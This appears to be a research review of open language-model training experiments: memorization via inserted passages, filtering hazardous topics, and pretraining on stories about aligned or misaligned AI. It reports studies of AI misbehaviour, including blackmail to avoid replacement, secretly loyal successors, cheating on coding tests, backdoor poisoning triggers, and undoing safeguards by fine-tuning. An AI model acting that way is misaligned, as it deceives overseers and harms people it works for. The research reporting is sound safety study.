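Even models from one developer can be hard to compare. OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B came out a year apart and differ in data, architecture and length of training. Olmo Hybrid 7B, which replaces much of the attention with recurrent layers, is a better match for Olmo 3 7B. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) compared these two at 30 matching points in training, on text from six domains. The hybrid's advantage was larger on a filtered set of tokens than on all tokens, in every domain and at every checkpoint. Successive checkpoints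 of one run are closely related, as the paper acknowledges, so consistency across them can't replace testing a second pair of runs.

### How far the open runs have come

Pythia trained on a fiftieth as much text as Llama 3. Token counts no longer separate the largest open runs from commercial ones, since Marin 535B finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens on November 5, 2026, according to Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*. Compute still does. A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in training is

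$$C \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

For Marin 535B this comes to about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls it the largest open and live training run in history, which is fair by total parameters. But Apertus 70B, whose parameters are all active, comes to about $6 \times 10^{24}$. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, comes to about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$, roughly six times Apertus and fifteen times Marin 535B.

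The clearest measure of Snowball's performance is Feuer's (2026) estimate, in *Post-Training in the Open*, that it is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. It must be further behind the largest commercial models. In Marin's own tests, Snowball's average rank was 8.13, compared with 8.93 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS (lower is better), a difference well within the margin of error.

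The open runs have done better at making training predictable. Marin posts a forecast of the final loss before a large run begins, so it can't quietly drop a forecast that fails. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the final loss of a model with 129 billion parameters was within 1% of its forecast. Dial reports the same for Snowball, and neither run had a loss spike. This supports using small runs to predict the loss of large ones, though forecasting loss is not the same as forecasting particular abilities.

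### The gap in post-training

Open post-training data can already help researchers trace a model's behaviour to specific training examples. Preference training, a common stage of post-training, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled as better. In Olmo 3, this stage improved general capabilities but also made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals. According to Ai2, the interpretability company Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. Goodfire could then alter the data and measure the effect against Ai2's official checkpoints. It could have detected the change with open weights alone, but it needed the data to find the examples behind it.

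Reinforcement learning is harder to make open because it needs tasks rather than documents. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) lists what each task requires: an environment that can be reset, a goal, tools to act with, and a grader that scores the result. Software projects come closest to supplying all of these, but few of their code changes become usable tasks. SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, started with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects and ended with 2,294 usable tasks. OpenAI hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of these tasks, and they flagged more than two thirds for problems such as vague instructions or unfair tests. A later audit found faults in about a sixth of the 500 tasks that OpenAI had kept.

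Feuer says that some companies buy private task collections and build their own reinforcement learning software. Marin built its software in the open and recorded how each post-trained version of Snowball descends from earlier ones. The released model has 14 models in its ancestry, linked by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, preference training and merging of weights, and most versions got worse on at least some benchmarks. Outsiders can retrace those steps, but they have no comparable record for a frontier model.

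Compute is also a growing obstacle. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that the resources required are rapidly putting complete frontier post-training out of reach, much as happened with pretraining by early 2023. Publishing more tasks and graders would not be enough for a university to repeat such a run.

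## What do experiments that insert text into pretraining data show?

With an open corpus, researchers can see what a model was trained on, but not how any one passage affected it. To find out whether the model memorized a sentence or could have predicted it anyway, they need to know what it would have done had it never seen the sentence. A single training run can't show how the model behaves both with and without the sentence in its training data, so experimenters have to build the missing comparison.

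### Training with and without a document

The most direct approach is to train many models, some with the document and some without. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined the counterfactual memorization of a document $x$ as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

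Here $S$ is a random subset of the corpus, $A(S)$ is the model that results from training on it, and $M$ is the share of tokens in $x$ that the model predicts correctly. The first term is the average of $M$ over models trained on $x$, and the second is its average over the other models.

For each of three corpora, the team trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of roughly two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the team could use the same 400 models to score every document by how much training on it raised accuracy on it. A news bulletin written in capitals scored 0.65, a gain of 65 percentage points. Notices about stock options scored 0.04 because they were near-copies of one another with the company and prices changed, so a model that missed one notice learned the pattern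 from the others. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models that had seen them predicted them badly.

This method requires far too much compute for large models. Training one 8-billion-parameter Hubble model on 100 billion tokens took 7,620 GPU-hours, so training 400 of them would take about 3 million GPU-hours. The whole Hubble project used about 200,000.

### Injecting text from a checkpoint

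Starting from a partly trained model takes less compute, because the experiment only has to run the additional training steps. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, took Pythia checkpoints and continued training each one in two ways. The control run used the next stretch of Pythia's original data. The treatment run used the same data, but with new sequences replacing some of it at a chosen frequency. The new sequences came from web pages published after the cutoff date of Pythia's corpus.

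One experiment lasted 200 steps and showed the model each new sequence once, in the first batch. With 128 sequences per batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite at best about 12 tokens of a sequence, and it recited fewer with larger batches. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024 sequences, so Huang and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that a model of this size or smaller would memorize an arbitrary passage after one exposure. They also examined passages that seemed very rare in the training data but that the finished model could recite. About half were templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt. Most of the others were variants of more common text or followed an obvious pattern, such as a number sequence.

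Later checkpoints memorized longer stretches of text than earlier ones, so a model gets better at memorizing as it trains. But these runs are too short to show whether a passage seen near the start of pretraining is still memorized at the end.

### How Hubble inserts a passage

Hubble covers whole pretraining runs. Its eight main models combine two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two corpora (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two versions. The standard version reads filtered web text. The perturbed version reads almost exactly the same text with extra passages spliced in, including book excerpts, recent Wikipedia articles, invented biographies, court records, chats and benchmark questions. Wei and colleagues inserted each copy of a passage as follows:

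1. They drew a random training sequence, which consists of 2,048 tokens of documents joined end to end, with a marker between each pair.
2. They chose a gap between two documents and put the passage there, with its own markers.
3. They cut the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting into the passage.

Each sequence received at most one passage. The number of copies of each passage was also assigned at random: 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256, with fewer levels for the smaller sets of passages. About 28 times as many passages were left out as were inserted 256 times. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

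Zhang and colleagues had averaged over many models to score one document, whereas Wei and colleagues average over many passages within one model. Because the number of copies is assigned at random, the passages with 16 copies are on average as easy, well known and well written as those with none, so any difference in the model's behavior on them comes from the copies. Using one model takes less compute than training many, but it yields the average effect for a type of text rather than the effect for a particular document.

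The Allegro Lab, which created Hubble, also released the intermediate checkpoints and optimizer state, so others can resume a Hubble run partway through. Huang, Yang and Potts, by contrast, had to reconstruct the optimizer state with additional training.

### 256 copies in two corpora

Both corpora contain the same insertions, so a passage with 256 copies in the smaller corpus also has 256 in the larger one, but they are spread across five times as much text.

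| | 100 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 48,000 | 238,500 |
| Average distance between copies | 188 steps, or 391 million tokens | 932 steps, or 1.95 billion tokens |
| Inserted passages per batch of 1,024 sequences | 17 | 3.4 |
| Copies needed for the same rate | 256 | 1,280 |

A 1,000-character book excerpt is roughly 250 tokens, so 256 copies come to about 64,000 tokens. That is one token in 1.6 million in the smaller corpus and one in 7.8 million in the larger.

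With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less from the larger corpus on nearly every test. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that the risk of memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. The direction of the effect is well supported, but it is less certain that equal rates produce equal memorization, because the experiment didn't test exactly the same rate in both corpora. The closest rates were one copy every 6.3 billion tokens (16 copies in the smaller corpus) and one every 7.8 billion (64 copies in the larger).

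Model size has the opposite effect. Membership inference means trying to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest method guesses that a text was included if the model's loss on it is low. The table gives the team's exact figures for the probability that this method ranks a randomly chosen inserted passage above a randomly chosen passage with no copies in the data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All the models trained on 500 billion tokens.

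| Copies | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book passages, 1 billion parameters | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Book passages, 8 billion parameters | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Biographies, 1 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Biographies, 8 billion parameters | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Book passages, 8 billion parameters, standard version | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

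The larger model, which has eight times the parameters, did about as well with 16 copies as the smaller one did with 64. The standard model in the last row is a control that saw none of these passages. Its scores reach 0.55 by chance, so the 0.54 for a single copy of a book passage could also be due to chance.

In other tests, inserting a single copy of a question and its answer was enough to raise accuracy on three sets of benchmark questions in the models trained on 100 billion tokens. This did not make the models better at the task itself. On questions that had not been inserted, the perturbed models mostly did no better than the standard ones, and they did worse on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution.

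### When the model sees the passage

To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, limiting the insertions to one half or one quarter of the run. When 256 copies are inserted within one quarter, they appear about 47 steps apart. If that is the first quarter, the model then trains for 36,000 steps without any copies.

The model trained on the passages only in the first quarter of training showed no memorization of them at the end. The model trained on them only in the last quarter had memorized more than the ordinary perturbed model, which was trained on them throughout. In checkpoints taken every 2,000 steps, memorization of Wikipedia passages and paraphrased sentences with 256 copies rose while the copies were appearing in the training data, peaked when they stopped and then declined.

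By contrast, Biderman and colleagues found that memorized passages in Pythia occurred at a steady rate throughout training. The two results are probably compatible. Many passages that a model memorizes from a natural corpus appear in it more than once, so the position of one copy is weak evidence of when the model last saw another. Hubble's timing runs removed those later copies.

Wei and colleagues recommend that developers train on larger corpora and place sensitive text early in training. But their tests set only a lower limit on what a model has retained, because a better prompt might recover more. They also did not repeat the timing runs with an 8-billion-parameter model.

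### Do the insertions disturb one another?

Each perturbed run contains thousands of different inserted passages, so one insertion could affect what the model learns from another. To check this, Wei and colleagues trained three 1-billion-parameter models, inserting only the copyright passages into the training data of one, only the privacy passages for another, and only the benchmark passages for the third. On its own category, each model behaved like the model trained with all the insertions. This supports comparisons between whole categories, but does not rule out interference between individual passages.

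Such interference did occur within one category, ELLie, which tests sentences with omitted words. ELLie contains groups of questions that share a first sentence. The random assignment split these groups, so one question might have 16 copies and a nearly identical one might have none. Standard models scored close to zero on ELLie, while perturbed models scored above 50% even on questions with no copies. Wei and colleagues therefore excluded ELLie from the study of dilution.

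The invented biographies have a milder form of the same problem. They follow a template, and perturbed models predicted even biographies with no copies in their training data better than standard models did. Comparing a perturbed model with a standard one therefore measures this general familiarity together with what the model learned about a particular person, while comparing biographies within the perturbed model isolates the latter. Such checks matter more when many separate studies are combined in one run, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did.

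### Why small models fail to learn rare tasks

If a model gradually forgets a passage it no longer sees, it might also gradually forget a rare skill between one example and the next. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that this happens mainly in small models. They developed the idea in a toy model, then tested it by injecting new tasks into OLMo pretraining.

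The toy model learns a mixture of linear regression tasks, 32 in most experiments. Task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data. Its answers depend on several features, which are directions in the input, and feature $j$ has strength $\lambda_{k,j}$. No two tasks share a feature. The network compresses the input to $N$ numbers, where $N$ is its width, and a separate readout for each task turns them into an answer. Huang and colleagues proved that the best possible network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility:

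$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

Suppose that one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and that each task's features have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The utilities for the common task are 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the best feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05. A network of width 4 uses all its capacity on the common task, while a network of width 5 also learns the best feature of the rare one. The narrower network could have learned the rare task if it had trained on nothing else, so it fails because the two tasks compete for capacity. More training didn't help in the experiments, where the loss stopped improving even in runs ten times as long.

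This ranking describes the end of training. To show how the tasks compete during training, Huang and colleagues analysed a single neuron that two tasks share. An example of the rare task turns the neuron towards that task by a small angle $\theta_0$, and each common example that follows turns it part of the way back. At a learning rate of $\eta$, each common example removes a fraction $2\eta$ of the remaining angle, so a fraction of about $(1-2\eta)^G$ is left after $G$ common examples. With $\eta = 0.01$, about 82% is left after 10 common examples and 13% after 100. If the next rare example comes later than that, very little of the original angle is left for it to add to.

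A wider network can escape this loop. Once it has learned the common tasks well, they produce little error and therefore small updates, which leave the rare task's features mostly intact. Huang and colleagues proved an upper bound on these updates that shrinks with the square root of the common-task signal still to be learned. They also withheld the rare task for long stretches, such as 1,280 steps, and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to keep improving with later batches.

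### Testing the toy model in OLMo

For the larger test, the team pretrained OLMo models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They invented two tasks that are very unlikely to occur in ordinary text. Both use a hidden table that assigns a value from 0 to 99 to each of 100 random tokens. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a third that indicates whether the first has the lower value. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means true. In the addition task, the third token is the one whose value equals the sum of the first two tokens' values, modulo 100.

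Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and training could use only half of them, so a model that answers the other half correctly must have learned the underlying rule. Hubble's passages instead test what a model retains from exact copies. The frequencies ranged from about a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a run of 50,000 steps includes about 5,000 examples.

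| Prediction from the toy model | Test in OLMo | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wider networks learn rarer tasks | Vary model size and task frequency | Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies |
| Long gaps impair learning, even at the same overall frequency | Inject *n* examples every *n* batches, with *n* from 1 to 100 | Loss was higher with long gaps and nearly unchanged with short ones |
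| Wider networks hold more of a rare task's features | Find the features in the model's internal activity and measure them | Larger models acquired them faster |
| Common tasks interfere less in wider networks | Compare the updates from ordinary text with the direction that improves the task | Nearly unrelated at 1 billion parameters, erratic at 20 million |

The team also tested whether the features had a causal effect on the model's answers. In a model that had learned the comparison task, they found a single direction in the first layer's activity that encoded the order of the 100 tokens. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from another example, the model's answer changed as predicted 96% of the time.

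The evidence on interference is weaker. Huang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between updates from ordinary text and updates from the comparison task, which is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It averaged 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly zero, ± 0.02, in the 1-billion-parameter model. On average, then, ordinary text pushed the small model slightly towards the task. The large swings from batch to batch are consistent with other text repeatedly disturbing the same neurons, but they don't show that it erases the task.

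The design of the injected tasks also favours the toy model, in which tasks share no features. A task built on a secret table of random tokens likewise shares almost nothing with the rest of the corpus. A naturally rare task, such as arithmetic in an unusual notation, could share much with common tasks, so a small model might learn it at a lower frequency than these results suggest. Huang and colleagues present their account as one of several complementary explanations for the benefits of scale. It suggests that adding examples of a skill may be cheaper than training a larger model.

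### What random insertion cannot settle

Random assignment removes confounds that have misled earlier work. One benchmark for membership inference treated Wikipedia articles from before a model's cutoff date as seen and later ones as unseen, but later analyses found that clues to the date were enough to separate the two groups. Hubble's seen and unseen passages differ only by chance. Its known copy counts also make Hubble a fair test of unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods on half of the passages with 256 copies, and all three also damaged the model's memory of the other half.

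Randomization makes inserted passages comparable with one another, but it doesn't make them comparable with natural text. Hubble's passages are short, appear whole, and are mostly repeated word for word, while facts on the web appear in many wordings. In one variant, GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the biographies so that every copy was different. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on these rewrites could pick a biography's missing detail from a list of options 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on exact copies. But when the prompt contained only the person's name, the model trained on rewrites did better if the biographies had been inserted many times. Tests with exact copies can therefore understate how well a model would learn a fact from varied wordings.

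How natural a text is also affects how well models remember it. In the 2024 Pythia experiments, Huang and colleagues injected ordinary passages and versions with their tokens shuffled, and the models generally memorized less of the shuffled ones. So a random password may need a different number of copies than a paragraph from a novel before a model memorizes it, even in the same run.

Hubble also has only one run for each combination of size, corpus and version. Averaging over many passages gives a precise result for that run, but it doesn't show how much the result would change with another random seed.

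The results on timing are the hardest to extrapolate to larger models. If larger models retain rare material for longer, as the OLMo experiments suggest, placing sensitive text early in training may protect it less in a frontier model than it did in a 1-billion-parameter model. Repeating Hubble's first-quarter run with an 8-billion-parameter model would test this directly.

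## What happens when a whole topic is removed from or added to pretraining data?

Randomly inserted passages, like those in Hubble, show what a model retains from individual texts. To learn how a whole topic shapes a model, researchers train two or more models from random weights, changing only one kind of document in the corpus. The models have the same architecture and settings and train on about the same number of tokens.

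Two studies removed or added whole topics in the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed hazardous scientific text, and *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) removed or added text about AI. Each *Alignment Pretraining* model took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, or roughly $35,000. The team could not afford repeat runs with other random seeds, so small differences between its models may be due to chance.

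### How to take a topic out of a corpus

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so a program has to choose which ones to remove. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist that flagged any document containing a term such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or combining a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". They preferred removing too much to missing something, and the list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a course on professional networking. Ordinary technical terms such as "machine learning" were among the most common triggers, so the filter removed much more than stories about dangerous AI.

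A trained classifier can be more selective, but it needs good labels, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes getting them at scale as a critical challenge. Unwanted passages also appear in otherwise useful documents, so removing whole documents also discards the useful text around them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examines filtering individual tokens instead.

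The experimenter then has to make up for the missing text, since a model trained on less text might be worse for that reason alone. Tice and colleagues drew replacements at random from the remaining documents, so their filtered model was trained on 453.5 billion distinct tokens, with some repeated to reach 500 billion. O'Brien and colleagues substituted documents that a blocklist had flagged but a classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) left the unwanted documents in place but ignored the loss on them, so every batch stayed the same and the model was never trained to predict the unwanted text.

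### Removing knowledge

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo the safeguards added in post-training. O'Brien and colleagues asked whether a model that had never learned hazardous material would be harder to misuse. They trained models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on a hazardous area of biology.

The filter had two stages. A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents in the field, and any training document containing at least two of those terms went to a small classifier. About 8% of pretraining documents reached the classifier. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed all of those documents.

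The team measured knowledge of the topic with a public multiple-choice benchmark. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare the options.

On this second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous topics. The team saw no decline in unrelated abilities, such as common sense, text comprehension and knowledge of other subjects.

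Filtering had a clearer advantage when the team tried to restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous text, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards withstood. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is probably because circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas the filtered models had little to recover.

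The filtered models could still use hazardous information when a prompt supplied it. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. This is a serious limitation for frontier models, which can often search the web, although a user with the same search tool may gain little from the model.

The team tested only one model size and left the effect of scale to future work. Filtering may be less effective for frontier models. Hubble's larger models needed fewer copies of a passage to memorize it, so the few documents that a filter misses could be enough for a frontier model to learn something that a 6.9-billion-parameter model would not.

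### Adding stories about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* is about how text describing AI affects a model's behaviour. Web text contains many accounts of AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model trained on these accounts might predict that an AI would act this way, and then do so itself when told that it is an AI. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned AI acts against the intentions of the people it is supposed to serve.

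Tice and colleagues compared four models. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better text in a last stage of pretraining called midtraining. The first model's data was unfiltered, and the second's had almost all discussion of AI removed. The other two models were trained on unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of both stages. One model's synthetic documents described AIs that chose a misaligned action, and the other's described AIs that considered such an action and rejected it. These documents were written as news reports, research papers, lectures and science fiction.

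Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, the team had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind describing similar situations. It generated none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks.

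The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two columns are for post-trained models that were told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Articles, base model | Textbooks, base model | Articles, post-trained | Textbooks, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned AI added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
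| Aligned AI added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

Documents about aligned AI had a large effect, which extended to the textbook questions. Documents about misaligned AI raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook questions. The rise to 51% is hard to interpret because guessing between two options gives 50%, the unfiltered model was already close to that, and its answers depended more on the order of the options than any other model's did.

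The evidence that such documents can do harm is better. When the team added them only during midtraining, misaligned choices rose to 67% on the article questions and 60% on the textbook questions. Adding them in a further billion tokens of training after midtraining raised the rates to 74% and 68%.

Filtering alone lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, but the filter also removed technical and favourable text about AI, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of stories about bad AI. Documents about aligned AI lowered the rate to 9% on their own and to 4% when combined with the filter. In an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a team member advised against filtering out discussion of AI, because models would then understand the subject worse and be less useful for alignment research and policy advice.

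Public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, had much less effect than the targeted documents. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the main reason may be that the targeted documents resemble the test questions. The textbook questions rule out simple memorization, but they have the same format and author, so they don't test generalization to very different questions.

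The added documents also lowered average scores on seven standard benchmarks. After post-training, the model trained with documents about aligned AI throughout scored 45%, compared with 47% when the documents were added late and 49% for the unfiltered model.

### What survives post-training?

All four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The model trained on documents about aligned AI kept its lead, making misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the unfiltered model. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI also did better than the unfiltered one, at 21%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But adding the same kind of documents late was harmful, and the post-trained models chose the misaligned action 42–43% of the time.

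The team also tested finished models from other developers with the same prompt. On the article questions, OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned action 8% of the time, Olmo 3 7B 13% and Llama 2 7B 19%. These models differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but their results show that a model can reach a low rate without these added documents. The unfiltered baseline had unusually large room for improvement.

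An earlier abstract of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that harmless fine-tuning made models drift back towards their behaviour before post-training. The February 2026 version found no such drift over about 729 million tokens of fine-tuning. It also found no protection against emergent misalignment, as all four models became misaligned in general after training on bad advice in one area, such as medicine.

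### Does it have to start early?

Adding documents late lets a developer reuse an existing base model, and in Tice and colleagues' experiment it worked nearly as well as adding them from the start. After post-training, the model trained on documents about aligned AI only in the last billion tokens matched the one trained on them throughout, with both at 9%.

Minder and colleagues reached a different conclusion with another kind of text. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of pretraining documents, each evaluating the preceding text against a written set of values. The annotated text was half harmful and half harmless. They trained matched models under five conditions: comments throughout, comments only at the end, both, neither, and harmful text filtered out. Models with 1.7 billion parameters were trained on 100 billion tokens, and those with 3 billion parameters on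 500 billion tokens.

Models followed the written values more closely with early comments than with late ones. Early comments also reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, and their advantage over late comments grew from about 4 percentage points at the smaller scale to 19 at the larger. Early intervention may therefore matter more at scale, but only two scales were compared, and model size and data grew together. Late comments were enough to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

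In an early report on the same project, Minder, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit disappeared if post-training marked the assistant's replies with a different token from the one that had introduced the comments. Filtering out harmful text made models no safer, or slightly less safe.

That seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, but O'Brien and colleagues had already proposed an explanation for similar results. They suggested that filtering can remove precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small set of documents. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to be toxic or to attempt a harmful request, and it may have to recognize bad behaviour to avoid it. The drop from 45% to 31% in *Alignment Pretraining* doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because filtering there did change how the model tended to behave.

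### From written answers to capable agents

The models in *Alignment Pretraining* are far smaller than frontier models and had no reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They also chose only between two written options. A frontier model working as an agent takes many steps, uses tools, and may never face such a clearly labelled choice.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* addressed several of these gaps. Researchers took a pretrained model the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and trained two copies on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, about aligned AI for one copy and misaligned AI for the other. A third copy skipped this step. All three then had fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

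The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, though with smaller gaps. On most of the chat tests, the two models trained on documents scored about the same, and neither scored below the model trained without them. Average scores did not differ significantly on agentic tests, which included secret rule-breaking and coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. So in this model, answers to the written scenarios did not predict behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI notes that it may have used too few documents, and it did not test adding them throughout pretraining.

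Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on stories about AIs that behave well and on texts about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the values Claude should have. The stories were not about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% in a simulated workplace where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. The two studies also used different documents and tests, so it is unclear which difference explains Anthropic's better result.

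AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining is a smaller influence than post-training, and points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the assistant it was trained to be, not like a hostile AI from fiction. Kutasov and colleagues, however, report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. They infer that the model falls back on expectations from pretraining where safety training has gaps. Both views can be right if pretraining matters mainly in situations that post-training does not cover.

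In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training can override those expectations, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. They trained the largest on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who assign ships to trade routes according to a charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

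The documents still raised compliance with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated, from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion parameters. In a 26-billion-parameter model that answered without written reasoning, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but only 8 after reinforcement learning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit anyway.

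On this evidence, the results of *Deep Ignorance* are more likely to carry over to frontier models than those of *Alignment Pretraining*, because restoring missing knowledge takes a supply of specialist text, while a few examples can change a tendency. Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, now says that its method is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" when production post-training follows. The group has moved from full pretraining runs to midtraining larger open models, mostly one with 120 billion parameters. It plans to train them with the agentic reinforcement learning that its original experiment left out.

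## Can many pretraining experiments share one training run?

Few questions about training data seem to justify a full pretraining run on their own. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, ICLR 2026) combines ten experiments in a single run. Bordt and Pawelczyk reason that pretraining teaches a model many tasks at once, so researchers should be able to intervene on several of them at once. Developers already make several changes to a large model at the same time.

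### Ten experiments, one model

Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained OLMo-2-1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters despite its name, on 210 billion tokens. They used the original run's starting weights and text order, except where an experiment changed the data. The original run was far longer, so to get a matched control they took its checkpoint at step 90,000 and trained it for another 10,000 steps on unaltered text, lowering the learning rate to zero as in their own run. This took a tenth of the compute needed to train a control from scratch.

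The shared run took 15 days on one machine with eight H100 graphics processors. Ten separate runs would have taken five months on the same machine. The same changes were also made in models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

Bordt and Pawelczyk altered 3.7 billion tokens in all, or 1.8% of the data:

| Experiment | Change to the training data | Million tokens | Earlier finding reproduced |
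|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | Paraphrased texts about fictional entities | 26 | – |
| Mathematical reasoning | 500,000 synthetic word problems | 180 | – |
| Benchmark contamination | Test questions with their answers | 106 | More copies inflate scores more, and much of the effect fades |
| Memorization patterns | Dialogues with odd tokens at the end | 246 | Rare tokens make a text easiest to detect |
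| Verbatim memorization | Other text in place of every exact copy of 1,000 passages | 1,100 | A model can recite passages it never saw word for word |
| Poisoning | Examples that tie a trigger string to bad behaviour | 235 | Changing 0.1% of the data or less is enough |
| Forgetting curves | Nine whole batches swapped for others | 19 | Loss on a batch drops after training on it, then largely recovers |
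| Watermarks | Random noise added to token embeddings | 210 | – |
| News articles | Articles repeated whole or in pieces | 152 | – |
| Random replacements | Other text from the same corpus | 1,500 | – |

The last two experiments have no published results yet. Another research group designed the random replacements without knowing the details of the other nine experiments, as a first trial of sharing a training run between teams.

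### Results from the shared run

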